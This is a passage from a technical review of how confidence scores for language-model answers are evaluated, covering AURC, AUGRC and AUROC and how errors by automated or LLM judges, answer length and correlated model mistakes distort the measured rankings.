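If the confidence scores are random, the accepted answers are a random sample of all the answers, so their expected error rate equals the overall error rate at every coverage. The expected AURC, which is the average over all coverages, therefore also equals the overall error rate, which is 0.4 for the ten answers. A model can lower its AURC by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

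This makes raw AURC values misleading when compared across models and question sets. Self-verification in Phalod's test separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the best of four confidence signals in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, even though its AURC was worse, at 0.143 against 0.119. Random ordering would have given an AURC of 0.398 in Phalod's test, but only 0.154 in the other paper, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 84.6% of a set of mathematics problems.

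Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. With m errors among N answers, that area is:

perfect AURC = (1/N) × [1/(N − m + 1) + 2/(N − m + 2) + … + m/N]

For the ten answers, the lowest possible AURC is (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10) ÷ 10 = 0.113. The actual AURC minus this minimum is the *excess AURC*, here 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. Geifman and colleagues approximate the minimum as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate. The approximation is very close for their 10,000 images (0.04800 against an exact 0.04802), but for the ten answers it gives 0.094, about a sixth too low.

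The subtraction was meant to allow comparisons across problems, but it only partly succeeds. By the same approximation, a random score has an excess AURC of −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.31 when the model is wrong on 40% of questions and 0.09 when it is wrong on 10%, so a random score looks about three times better on the more accurate model.

*When should we trust the annotation?* goes a step further and rescales AURC so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1:

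relative AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) ÷ (random AURC − perfect AURC)

The ten answers score 0.076 ÷ 0.287 = 0.26. The *prediction rejection ratio* reverses this scale, so 1 is perfect, 0 is random, and the ten answers score 0.74. With the approximation for the perfect area, the ratio is about 0.83 for self-verification in Phalod's test, 0.11 for the length-normalised probability, and 0.25 for the best signal on the mathematics problems.

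AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It does not measure accuracy, so perfect ordering gives 1 and random ordering gives 0.5 whatever the error rate. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. D ranks above E, F and H, and G ranks above H, so four pairs are in the wrong order and AUROC is 20/24 = 0.83.

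AUROC leaves out accuracy, which is a drawback when the methods being compared produce different answers. In Phalod's results for another model, Phi-2, self-verification had the higher AUROC on ARC-Challenge (0.759 against 0.693), but sequence probability had the lower, and therefore better, AURC (0.233 against 0.275). The two metrics can disagree because AUROC evaluates only the confidence score, while AURC also depends on the accuracy of the answers. *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Gu and Hopkins, 2023) surveys and compares selective methods for language tasks and proposes a separate metric, *refinement*, for evaluating the confidence function. Reporting accuracy, AUROC and AURC together lets readers see where an improvement came from.

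### How much a single error counts

AURC gives some errors much more weight than others. Once the system accepts an error at rank k, that error remains among the accepted answers at every later step. At step i it is one of i accepted answers, so it adds 1/i to the selective risk. Averaging over all N steps, the error contributes:

(1/N) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N]

D is at rank 4, so it contributes (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/10) ÷ 10 = 0.110. D is only one of the four errors, but it accounts for 58% of the total AURC of 0.189. J, the least confident error, contributes only 0.010. If D moved up three places to the top of the ranking, AURC would nearly double to 0.372. This is close to the 0.4 of a random ordering, even though AUROC would still be 0.71.

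*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives these weights for unlimited data. If G is the share of answers with confidence no higher than a given answer's, an error on that answer has weight −ln(1 − G). The weight is 0.7 in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 for an answer more confident than 90% of the others, and 4.6 at 99%. The weights average one over all answers, which also explains why AURC equals the error rate under random ordering.

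The same paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, analyses how well two estimators use a finite test set to approximate the AURC that unlimited data would give. One is the ordinary average of selective risks. The other gives the answer ranked r-th from the bottom a weight of −ln(1 − r/(N + 1)). The second always gives a lower value, 0.176 instead of 0.189 for the ten answers. Both are biased in general, but they approach the true value as the number of questions n grows, with an error of order √(ln n / n).

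This convergence is slightly slower than for a simple average such as the error rate. Going from 100 to 10,000 questions cuts √(ln n / n) by a factor of seven, whereas the typical error of a simple average falls by a factor of ten. The slower convergence comes from the confident answers. Zhou and colleagues show that the uncertainty in an answer's weight grows towards the top of the ranking, where the weights are largest.

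They also tested the estimators on image classifiers and on models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, splitting large test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples. The errors of both estimators shrank as the batches grew. SELE, an earlier approximation, was too low, and twice its value was usually too high. An evaluator can therefore keep the ordinary formula, but a value from a hundred questions should be reported with an uncertainty interval.

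### The generalised curve

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that an evaluation over all thresholds should average generalised risk rather than selective risk. Selective risk is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, while generalised risk is the probability that any question entering the system gets an answer that is both accepted and wrong. The area under the generalised risk curve is the AUGRC.

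The ten answers have an AUGRC of 0.12, calculated with the trapezoid rule starting from zero risk at zero coverage. Each accepted error adds 1/N to the generalised risk from that step onward, however many answers the system has accepted. An error at rank k therefore contributes (N − k + ½) ÷ N² to the AUGRC, which decreases linearly as k increases.

D still accounts for 54% of AUGRC, close to its 58% of AURC, because the two sets of weights don't differ much with only ten answers. With a thousand answers, an error in the top-ranked answer has 7.5 times the average weight in AURC but only about twice the average weight in AUGRC.

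Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that combines all thresholds:

1. It reflects both how often the answers are right and how well the scores rank them.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It judges the ranking by how many swaps would make it perfect, as AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one from outside the model.
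5. It works with losses other than right or wrong, such as partial credit.

They find that AUGRC meets all five. AUROC fails the first two because it ignores accuracy, and it also fails the fifth because it needs a right-or-wrong mark. AURC fails the second and third because of the weight it gives to confident errors. Two invented systems illustrate the failure, with marks running from the most confident answer to the least (R for right, W for wrong):

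| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | W R R R R R R W W W | R R R W W W R W R W |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.358 | 0.302 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.195 |

System X answers more questions correctly and ranks its answers better, yet it has the worse AURC because its most confident answer is wrong.

AUGRC can't go wrong in this way when every answer is simply right or wrong, because it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

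AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For the ten answers this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ordering, and the first is the amount added by ranking errors above right answers. Raising either accuracy or AUROC always lowers the total. If one randomly chosen answer's score sets the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that another randomly chosen answer is both wrong and accepted. It ranges from 0 to ½, and random scores give a value of half the error rate.

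The formula gives AUGRC from published figures. In Phalod's test, Qwen-7B had an accuracy of 0.602. Its AUROC was 0.555 with length-normalised probability and 0.886 with self-verification, so its AUGRC was 0.186 with the first and 0.107 with the second.

The formula also implies that AUGRC ranks confidence scores exactly as AUROC does when they rate the same set of answers, because accuracy is then the same for all of them. This is common with language models, where one generated answer can have a sequence probability, a stated confidence and a P(True) score. A prediction rejection ratio computed on the generalised curve also ranks them as AUROC does, because it equals 2 × AUROC − 1. For the ten answers it is 0.67, compared with 0.74 on the selective-risk curve, so papers that report the ratio need to say which curve they used.

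### Choosing between AURC and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. They ranked the scores on 500 random resamples of each test set, and the rankings were stable under both measures, so chance differences in the test data are unlikely to explain the changes.

The rankings changed less at the top. On the original test sets, the score that ranked first by AURC also ranked first, or tied for first, by AUGRC on all six datasets. None of the datasets involved generated text, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

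Luo and colleagues defend the heavy weight AURC puts on confident answers. These answers stay in the accepted set longest as the operator raises the threshold, so errors among them do the most damage to a cautious system. Their training method uses the AURC weights as rewards, positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues recommend AURC over AUROC for judging systems meant to run at low risk, because a high AUROC does not guarantee a low error rate among the most confident answers.

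Systems X and Y partly support this defence. At 30% coverage, System X has a selective risk of 33% and System Y has a selective risk of 0%. Their risks are equal at 40% coverage, and System X has the lower risk from 50% upwards. System Y, which has the better AURC, is therefore the better choice for someone who wants only a few very safe answers, despite its lower accuracy and AUROC. AURC also remains the most common measure in this field, so reporting it makes a new result easier to compare with old ones.

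The disagreement is about which coverages matter, and an evaluator who knows this can restrict the area to the relevant range. Traub and colleagues suggest this for AUGRC. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* does it for AURC by also computing the area up to 73.7% coverage. On the mathematics problems described earlier, the paper compared a count of how often entropy broke a monotonic pattern during the reasoning with a yes-or-no flag for the same pattern. Over the full curve, the count had an AURC of 0.119 and the flag 0.123, where lower is better. Over the restricted range, the flag was ahead by 0.001. The choice of range changed which signal ranked higher, though both margins are too small to carry much weight.

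A comparison by Traub and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gives the strongest reason for caution about AURC. One system had higher accuracy and a better ranking than its rival, yet its AURC was worse. Four of its 446 errors, all made with very high confidence, produced the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, and these peaks spanned about the first quarter of the images. When Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both systems, they found that the photographs were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of the errors that counted most towards AURC may not have been errors.

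## How judge errors distort the measured quality of a confidence score

Judge errors make some correct free-text answers look wrong and some wrong ones look right. How much this distorts an evaluation depends on both the number of errors and which answers they affect. If the judge errs equally often on confident and hesitant answers, the errors mostly make all confidence scores look weaker. If its errors depend on confidence, or on something related to it, they can make a poor score look better than a good one.

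### When errors are unrelated to confidence

Suppose a judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is actually right or wrong. The judge is then as likely to mark a right answer wrong when the model is confident as when it is hesitant. The same is true of marking a wrong answer right.

Santilli and colleagues work out in an appendix what this does to AUROC. Let P be the share of the judge's "right" marks that are correct, and N the share of its "wrong" marks that are correct. The measured AUROC compares answers marked right with answers marked wrong, which gives four kinds of pair:

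| Answer marked right | Answer marked wrong | Probability of this pair | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly right | truly wrong | P × N | true AUROC |
| truly right | truly right | P × (1 − N) | ½ |
| truly wrong | truly wrong | (1 − P) × N | ½ |
| truly wrong | truly right | (1 − P) × (1 − N) | 1 − true AUROC |

In the two middle rows, the answers are either both correct or both incorrect, so each is equally likely to rank higher. In the last row, both marks are wrong, which reverses the comparison.

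The measured AUROC is the sum of the last two columns multiplied together. To simplify it, write the true AUROC as ½ + d. Each row then contributes ½ times its probability, which adds up to ½. The first row also contributes d × PN and the last row subtracts d × (1 − P)(1 − N). The difference between these is d × (P + N − 1), so:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (P + N − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) had already derived an equivalent relation in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, though their purpose was to train classifiers on data with unreliable labels.

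If every mark is correct, P + N − 1 equals 1 and the measured AUROC equals the true AUROC. If the marks are random, P + N − 1 equals 0 and every confidence score has a measured AUROC of 0.5.

P and N depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a model gets 1,900 of 2,000 questions right. The judge marks 95 right answers and 95 wrong answers as wrong. N is therefore only 0.5, even though the judge is correct 95% of the time, because the model gave so few wrong answers.

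The next table shows what the same judge does to a confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.85.

| Model accuracy | P | N | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.815 |
| 80% | 0.987 | 0.826 | 0.785 |
| 90% | 0.994 | 0.679 | 0.735 |
| 95% | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.674 |

Nearly all the distortion in the last row comes from right answers that the judge marks wrong. If the judge's only error were marking 5% of right answers wrong, the measured AUROC would be 0.679. If its only error were marking 5% of wrong answers right, the measured AUROC would be 0.849. Strict judges such as exact match are therefore especially unsuitable for accurate models.

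Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for a judge that flips each mark with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues gives (1 − 2p) × (true AUROC − 0.5) on the right. This matches the general relation only when half the answers are right, because P and N then both equal 1 − p, and P + N − 1 equals 1 − 2p. Ielanskyi and colleagues state that they assume balanced classes, but in their own experiments the models' measured accuracy on question-answering sets ranged from 54% to 96%. With 5% judge error and a true AUROC of 0.85, their formula gives a measured AUROC of 0.815 at any accuracy, while the general relation gives 0.65 at 96% accuracy.

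### Which comparisons survive

When several confidence scores rate the same answers and the same judge marks them, P and N are the same for every score. On average, the judge's errors then pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and the ranking of the scores is unchanged if P + N is greater than 1. In a finite test set, the errors may by chance affect one score more than another, and the smaller differences between scores are harder to detect. At 95% accuracy, the judge in the table would reduce a true difference of 0.04 to 0.02.

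Judge errors distort AUROC values and can reverse the ranking of models that differ in accuracy. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy and a confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.90, while another has 50% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.75. With the same judge, their measured AUROCs are 0.699 and 0.725. An evaluator would conclude that the less accurate model is better at recognising its own mistakes, when it is much worse.

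When judge errors are independent of the confidence score, Santilli and colleagues describe measured AUROC as "noisy but unbiased" in their main text but as biased toward 0.5 in their appendix. An unbiased estimate is correct on average, and the derivation shows that measured AUROC is not, unless the judge makes no errors or the true value is 0.5. The appendix is therefore right about the value, while the main text is right only in the weaker sense that the errors don't systematically favour any one confidence score over another. A larger test set doesn't remove the bias, because more questions only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value.

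### A floor under selective risk

Selective risk can be worked out in the same way. Let r be the true selective risk among the accepted answers. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and b the share of right answers that it fails. The judge correctly marks r(1 − a) of the accepted answers wrong, and it mistakenly marks another (1 − r)b wrong. So:

measured risk = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

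*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a formula of the same form for the probability that an unreliable label is positive. It becomes the formula above if "wrong" is the positive label.

Suppose the true risk is 2%, the judge passes 10% of wrong answers, and it fails 5% of right ones. Among 1,000 accepted answers, 20 are wrong and 980 are right. The judge fails 18 of the wrong answers and 49 of the right ones, so the measured risk is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%. Almost three quarters of these apparent errors are right answers that the judge failed.

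Even if every accepted answer were right, the risk measured with this judge would be 5%. In general, the measured risk cannot go below b, however good the model and its confidence score are. An operator who wanted a risk below 5% would conclude that no threshold could achieve it.

If a judge passes a fraction a of wrong answers and fails a fraction b of right ones, its errors cancel when the true risk, the share of answers that are wrong, is b ÷ (a + b). With a = 10% and b = 5%, that is one third. The measured risk is too low above that level, because the judge passes more wrong answers than it fails right ones, and too high below it. The measured curve is therefore flatter than the true one. If raising the threshold cuts the true risk from 20% to 2%, the measured risk falls only from 22% to 6.7%, a little over a threefold reduction instead of a tenfold one.

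If a and b are the same at every level of confidence, averaging the measured risk over all coverages gives:

measured AURC = b + (1 − a − b) × true AURC

measured AUGRC = b/2 + (1 − a − b) × true AUGRC

The floor in the second line is b/2 because generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, and the average coverage is one half.

The relations for AURC and AUGRC, unlike the one for AUROC, do not contain the model's accuracy. If the judge has the same a and b for two models, and a + b is less than 1, ranking the models by AURC or AUGRC gives the true order even when their accuracies differ. Having the same a and b for both models is a demanding condition. For example, a judge that penalises length will mark more right answers as wrong for a wordy model than for a terse one.

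### When errors depend on confidence

So far, judge errors have been equally likely for high- and low-confidence answers. The ten answers from the first section show what can happen when they aren't. Suppose one judge passes D, a fairly confident wrong answer, and fails H, a less confident right answer. Another judge fails A, the most confident answer, which is right, and passes J, the least confident, which is wrong. Each judge grades the other eight answers accurately.

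| | Careful human graders | Judge that passes D and fails H | Judge that fails A and passes J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Judge's F1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Selective risk at 60% coverage | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.113 | 0.471 |

The confidence score looks perfect with the first judge and slightly worse than random with the second, even though the judges have the same accuracy and F1, and the model's measured accuracy is the same with both. The judges also have the same P (5/6) and N (3/4), so the formula for unrelated errors predicts an AUROC of 0.69 for both. They differ only in which answers they misjudge, so no measure of how often a judge is right can distinguish them.

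According to Santilli and colleagues, the measured AUROC will be too high if, among answers of equal correctness, the judge is more likely to pass those the model is more confident in, and too low if the judge is less likely to pass them. The distortion depends on the confidence score as well as the judge, so it can change how scores rank against each other.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also offer a formula for biased judges. It splits the measured AUROC into parts from correctly marked answers, incorrectly marked answers, and pairs with one of each. They set the last part to one half "by symmetry". This is reasonable if the judge's errors fall at random among the right answers and among the wrong answers, but not if they depend on confidence. For the ten answers, the formula gives 0.83 for the first judge and 0.63 for the second, compared with measured values of 1.00 and 0.46. The confidence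 score agrees with the first judge's marks in every mixed pair, but the formula counts only half of those pairs as successes. The formula is therefore least reliable when errors depend on confidence, which is also when they do the most harm.

A faulty reference answer can easily produce the second judge's pattern. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, but the accepted answers are mostly names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and has the reference answer "(Wild) at". A model that knows they are wild cats will probably say so with high confidence, and a judge that takes the reference literally will mark it wrong. Because these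 questions were selected for disagreement, they don't show how common such faults are in the whole set. But even a few can matter for AURC, because it gives the most weight to errors among the highest-ranked answers.

Judges may also err mainly on borderline answers, as people often do. Menon and colleagues study errors of roughly this kind, which become more common as the true label becomes less certain. They state that, under some further conditions, a method that learns to maximise AUROC on the unreliable labels will also maximise it on the true ones, given enough data. This is more useful for training a confidence score than for evaluating one, because an evaluator compares fixed scores, none of them the best possible, and the result doesn't guarantee that their order will be the same on both sets of labels.

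### Answer length as a shared cause

A confidence score does not usually depend on the judge's marks, and the judge does not see the score. Santilli and colleagues therefore reason that any link between the two must come from something in the question or the answer that affects both. They study answer length as an example.

Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, and so does ROUGE-L F1 when the reference is short. In the earlier example about the first powered flight, a ROUGE-L F1 judge failed a correct full sentence and passed the incorrect "Wilbur Wright". The full sentence will usually also have the lower sequence probability. The judge therefore tends to fail correct answers that have low confidence scores and pass incorrect answers that have high ones, like the judge that passes D and fails H.

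In an invented example, a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 60 of each are right. The judge passes 10 of the wrong short answers and fails 30 of the right long ones, so it judges 80% of the 200 answers correctly.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70 | 30 |
| Long answers | 30 | 70 |

A "confidence score" that is higher for short answers has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Its measured AUROC is 0.70, which an evaluator could easily mistake for the result of a useful score. Pairs in which the answer marked right is short and the one marked wrong is long contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and ties contribute half of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

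Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in practice. They applied seven judges and eight confidence scores to answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral). The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They kept the answers and confidence scores the same, changed only the judge, and averaged each score's AUROC over models and question sets.

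The ranking of the confidence scores depended on the judge. Sequence probability, length-normalised probability and trained probes changed rank the most. The three judges closest to the human graders (the prompted judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) gave more stable rankings, although the AUROC values still varied. Errors mostly unrelated to confidence would produce roughly this pattern.

Several of the confidence scores were correlated with response length, some positively and some negatively. Santilli and colleagues also tried using length, counted in tokens or characters, as a score. It was competitive with the other scores under the word-overlap and embedding judges, but came last under the language-model judges. They suggest that length may also explain why sequence probability did so well in an earlier benchmark, LM-Polygraph.

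This is good evidence that length distorts some published comparisons. It doesn't show how much of the reshuffling is due to length, because the evidence is correlational and other properties of an answer may vary with its length. Santilli and colleagues mention rare words as another possible shared cause. A rare word can lower the model's confidence and also make a word-overlap judge mark a correct answer wrong because the reference uses a more common word.

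Trained probes also depend on the judge when they are trained on its marks. Santilli and colleagues trained one version of their probe on marks from the prompted judge and another on ROUGE-L recall. If the same judge marks both the training and test answers, a probe can score better by learning to predict the judge's errors. For example, if the judge tends to mark long answers wrong, the probe may learn to give them low confidence, and this will raise its test score whether or not those answers are wrong.

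### Choosing a flattering judge

Since the ranking depends on the judge, a researcher can improve a method's apparent performance by picking the judge after seeing the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much 14 methods could gain this way. They recorded how often each method ranked in the top three on question-answering sets, first under a reference that averaged several prompted judges, and then under the judge and cut-off that favoured that method most.

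| Confidence score | Top-three frequency, reference | Top-three frequency, most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the model's most likely answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |

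Thirteen of the 14 methods improved, and the other stayed the same. Under the reference, length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three more often than any other method. With a favourable judge, answer length alone did just as well.

The reference consists of automated marks, so the middle column does not give the true frequencies. The experiment shows how much a researcher can change the ranking by choosing a different judge, but not which ranking is right. Length came last with the language-model judges used by Santilli and colleagues, but under the average of prompted judges here it was in the top three almost a third of the time. The models and question sets were different, and length may sometimes help predict correctness, since a model that doesn't know the answer may ramble. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a judge is biased merely because length does well.

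Researchers who use only prompted judges can still influence the result through their choice of judge and prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues graded each answer 14 times, varying the judge model, the prompt and the random sampling. When they relied on a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance was as high as 0.04. A 95% interval would extend about 0.08 in each direction, as large as many published differences between methods. A researcher who tries a few prompts and reports the best one could raise the measured performance by that much without realizing they had done anything improper.

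### Rankings checked against human marks

Ilia and Aziz used human marks to rank the confidence scores, which neither of the two experiments above did. For the twelve combinations of model and question set described earlier, they computed the AUROC of seven confidence scores and took the resulting ranking as the standard. Then they replaced the human marks with those of automated judges, which they had already sorted into good, medium and bad by F1.

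Under good judges, the best score usually stayed near the top, with an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 out of seven. Under bad judges, it stayed near the top in only three of the twelve combinations. In the other nine, its average rank was between 4.4 and 6.4, so a reader would probably have dismissed the best method available.

The clearest reversal was for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. These figures compare the confidence scores that ranked best and worst when humans marked the answers, and the values for bad judges are averages over those judges.

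| Confidence score | AUROC, human marks | AUROC, bad judges | Average rank, bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled answers that don't contradict the one given | 0.82 | 0.71 | 6.3 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.3 |

Errors unrelated to confidence would have pulled both values towards 0.5, but the value for predictive entropy moved far away from it. On ambiguous questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, bad judges reduced the AUROC of P(True) from 0.79 to 0.42. Unrelated errors would not, on average, push it past 0.5 either. Chance may have contributed to both results, because a judge as strict as exact match may mark only a few of 100 answers correct, and the AUROC then depends on where those few happen to rank.

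Ilia and Aziz conclude that judge errors do most harm to the most informative confidence scores. I think part of this pattern would appear with any judge that makes mistakes. Errors unrelated to confidence move every score's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion of its distance, so the score with the highest AUROC loses the most. A score that ranks first on 100 answers also probably got there partly by luck, and will tend to do worse when the marks change. But neither effect explains why the best score so often fell to fifth or sixth place, so the errors must have affected some scores more than others.

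Even good judges lowered the measured AUROC of the best score, stated confidence, from 0.92 to 0.81 on average for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Ilia and Aziz also measured how closely each judge's ranking matched the human one, giving more weight to agreement at the top. The match varied considerably even among judges with similar F1, between 0.8 and 0.9.

The three best judges for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA had similar F1, but plots of the confidence of the answers each one misjudged showed that their errors fell in different places. Errors by ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 seemed to lower the measured quality of stated confidence more than the prompted judges' errors did. GPT-5.4 mini's errors seemed to lower the measured quality of sequence probability more. For semantic entropy, ROUGE-L's errors seemed to raise measured quality about as often as they lowered it, with little overall effect.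 Each plot contained few errors, so these details may not hold elsewhere. But they show that a judge may be suitable for evaluating one confidence score and unsuitable for another, which also affects how an evaluator should validate the judge.

### One model family in three roles

Language-model judges avoid the worst problems with answer length, but they can share other weaknesses with the model under test. In many evaluations, the same family of models writes the answers, supplies the confidence scores and does the grading. Santilli and colleagues warn that a confidence score may look better than it is if the same model acts as the judge, although they expect the effect to be limited because such judges make relatively few errors. They also suggest that writing style might affect both a model's stated confidence and the judge's verdict.

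The danger is greater if models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this using many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models picked the same option when both answered a question incorrectly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong choices |
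|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities, so using a judge from a different company may help less than hoped. However, some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will choose the same right answer and both will be marked wrong.

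Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, grading other models against its answers instead of an answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was greater for models from the same company as the judge. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

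This is a harsher test than most evaluations of free text, where the judge sees a reference answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. The shared mistakes matter more when there is no reference, or when the reference is unclear and the judge falls back on what it knows. Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy, not the quality of confidence scores, but it is easy to see how the problem could carry over. A common misconception is likely to be a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence. Suppose a system accepts 60 answers, of which 50 are right and 10 repeat misconceptions that the judge shares. The true selective risk is 17%, but the judge will report zero. (People share some misconceptions with models too, which matters when a person is the fallback.)

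In a small direct example from Ilia and Aziz's data, Llama 3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions and was also one of the judges. The confidence score was the length-normalised probability the model gave to its own answer tokens. The model was a good judge by F1, but the wrong answers it marked correct tended to have high confidence, so its errors raised the score's measured AUROC more often than they lowered it.

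## Reducing and correcting judge errors

The simplest way to avoid judge errors is to choose tasks that don't need a judge. A program can check whether code passes its unit tests or whether a text meets stated constraints. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend such tasks and use COLLIE, the constrained-writing tasks described earlier, and BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python problems with unit tests. These tasks don't require choosing a judge's cut-off or prompt, so a researcher can't improve a method's result by changing the judge.

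An exact check still covers only what its designers thought of, so a program can pass every unit test and fail on an untested input. A more serious drawback is that the results may not carry over to factual questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues rated confidence scores with the Elo system, which chess uses to rank players. They treated each combination of model and dataset as a game between two scores, and computed separate ratings for question answering, constrained text and code. Different scores did well on different tasks. On code, where answers are long, the scores that stood out were sequence probability and EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal representations vary between sampled answers.

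They also tried tests that don't require answers to be marked. One checks whether a score indicates more uncertainty as more words in a passage are shuffled. This measures sensitivity to damaged input, which isn't the same as recognising wrong answers. For example, length normalisation helped on shuffled passages but hurt in almost every other test.

### Averaging over several judges

Factual questions with free-text answers usually need a judge, and an evaluator can rely less on any one judge by using several. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each combination of judge and prompt, then average the results. An alternative is to combine the marks by majority vote and compute a single AUROC, which can give a quite different result. The table below compares the two methods on the ten answers from the first section, using the two judges from the previous section and a third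 that passes G and fails C.

| Marks used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Careful human graders | 0.83 |
| Judge that passes D and fails H | 1.00 |
| Judge that fails A and passes J | 0.46 |
| Judge that passes G and fails C | 0.67 |
| Average of the three AUROC values | 0.71 |
| Majority vote of the three judges | 0.83 |

Ielanskyi and colleagues regard the judge, its prompt and its random sampling as sources of chance variation, so they average the AUROC values to find the result an evaluator would get on average. An AUROC computed from averaged marks is a different quantity. Their method also avoids having to decide how many votes make an answer right, and it shows how far the judges differ.

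However, the average keeps any bias the judges share. If each judge's errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, the average will also be too close to 0.5. The vote in the table recovers the human value only because no two judges make the same mistake. If two of them passed D, the vote would pass it too. I think evaluators should compute AUROC both ways, since a large gap between the average and the vote shows that the choice of judges matters.

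With a single judge, the standard deviation was as high as 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and further calls helped little after about ten. Four independent draws would be expected to halve it, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of draws. But the standard deviation measures only how much the result would change with a different selection of judges from the same pool, so it can't reveal mistakes that the whole pool makes.

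Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such shared mistakes. Their ten judges were five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, and the task was to pick the better of two responses. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is:

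effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number for the ten judges is about 3.5. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Stronger judges still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and averaged 92% accuracy on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave the three an effective number of only 1.4 independent judges. Mixing six strong judges with five small ones raised the effective number to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those same three judges alone. An evaluator should therefore not choose judges by their effective number alone.

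Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Ten judges marking 100 items produce 1,000 votes, which a careless significance test treats as 1,000 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues compared this test with one that counts each item once. In the worst of four categories, 28% of comparisons were significant only under the careless test. The share was 22% for factuality and at most 2% for mathematics and for following precise instructions. These judges chose between responses instead of marking answers against a reference, so the figures may differ for question answering. In either case, the evaluator should treat each question as one observation, however many judges vote on it.

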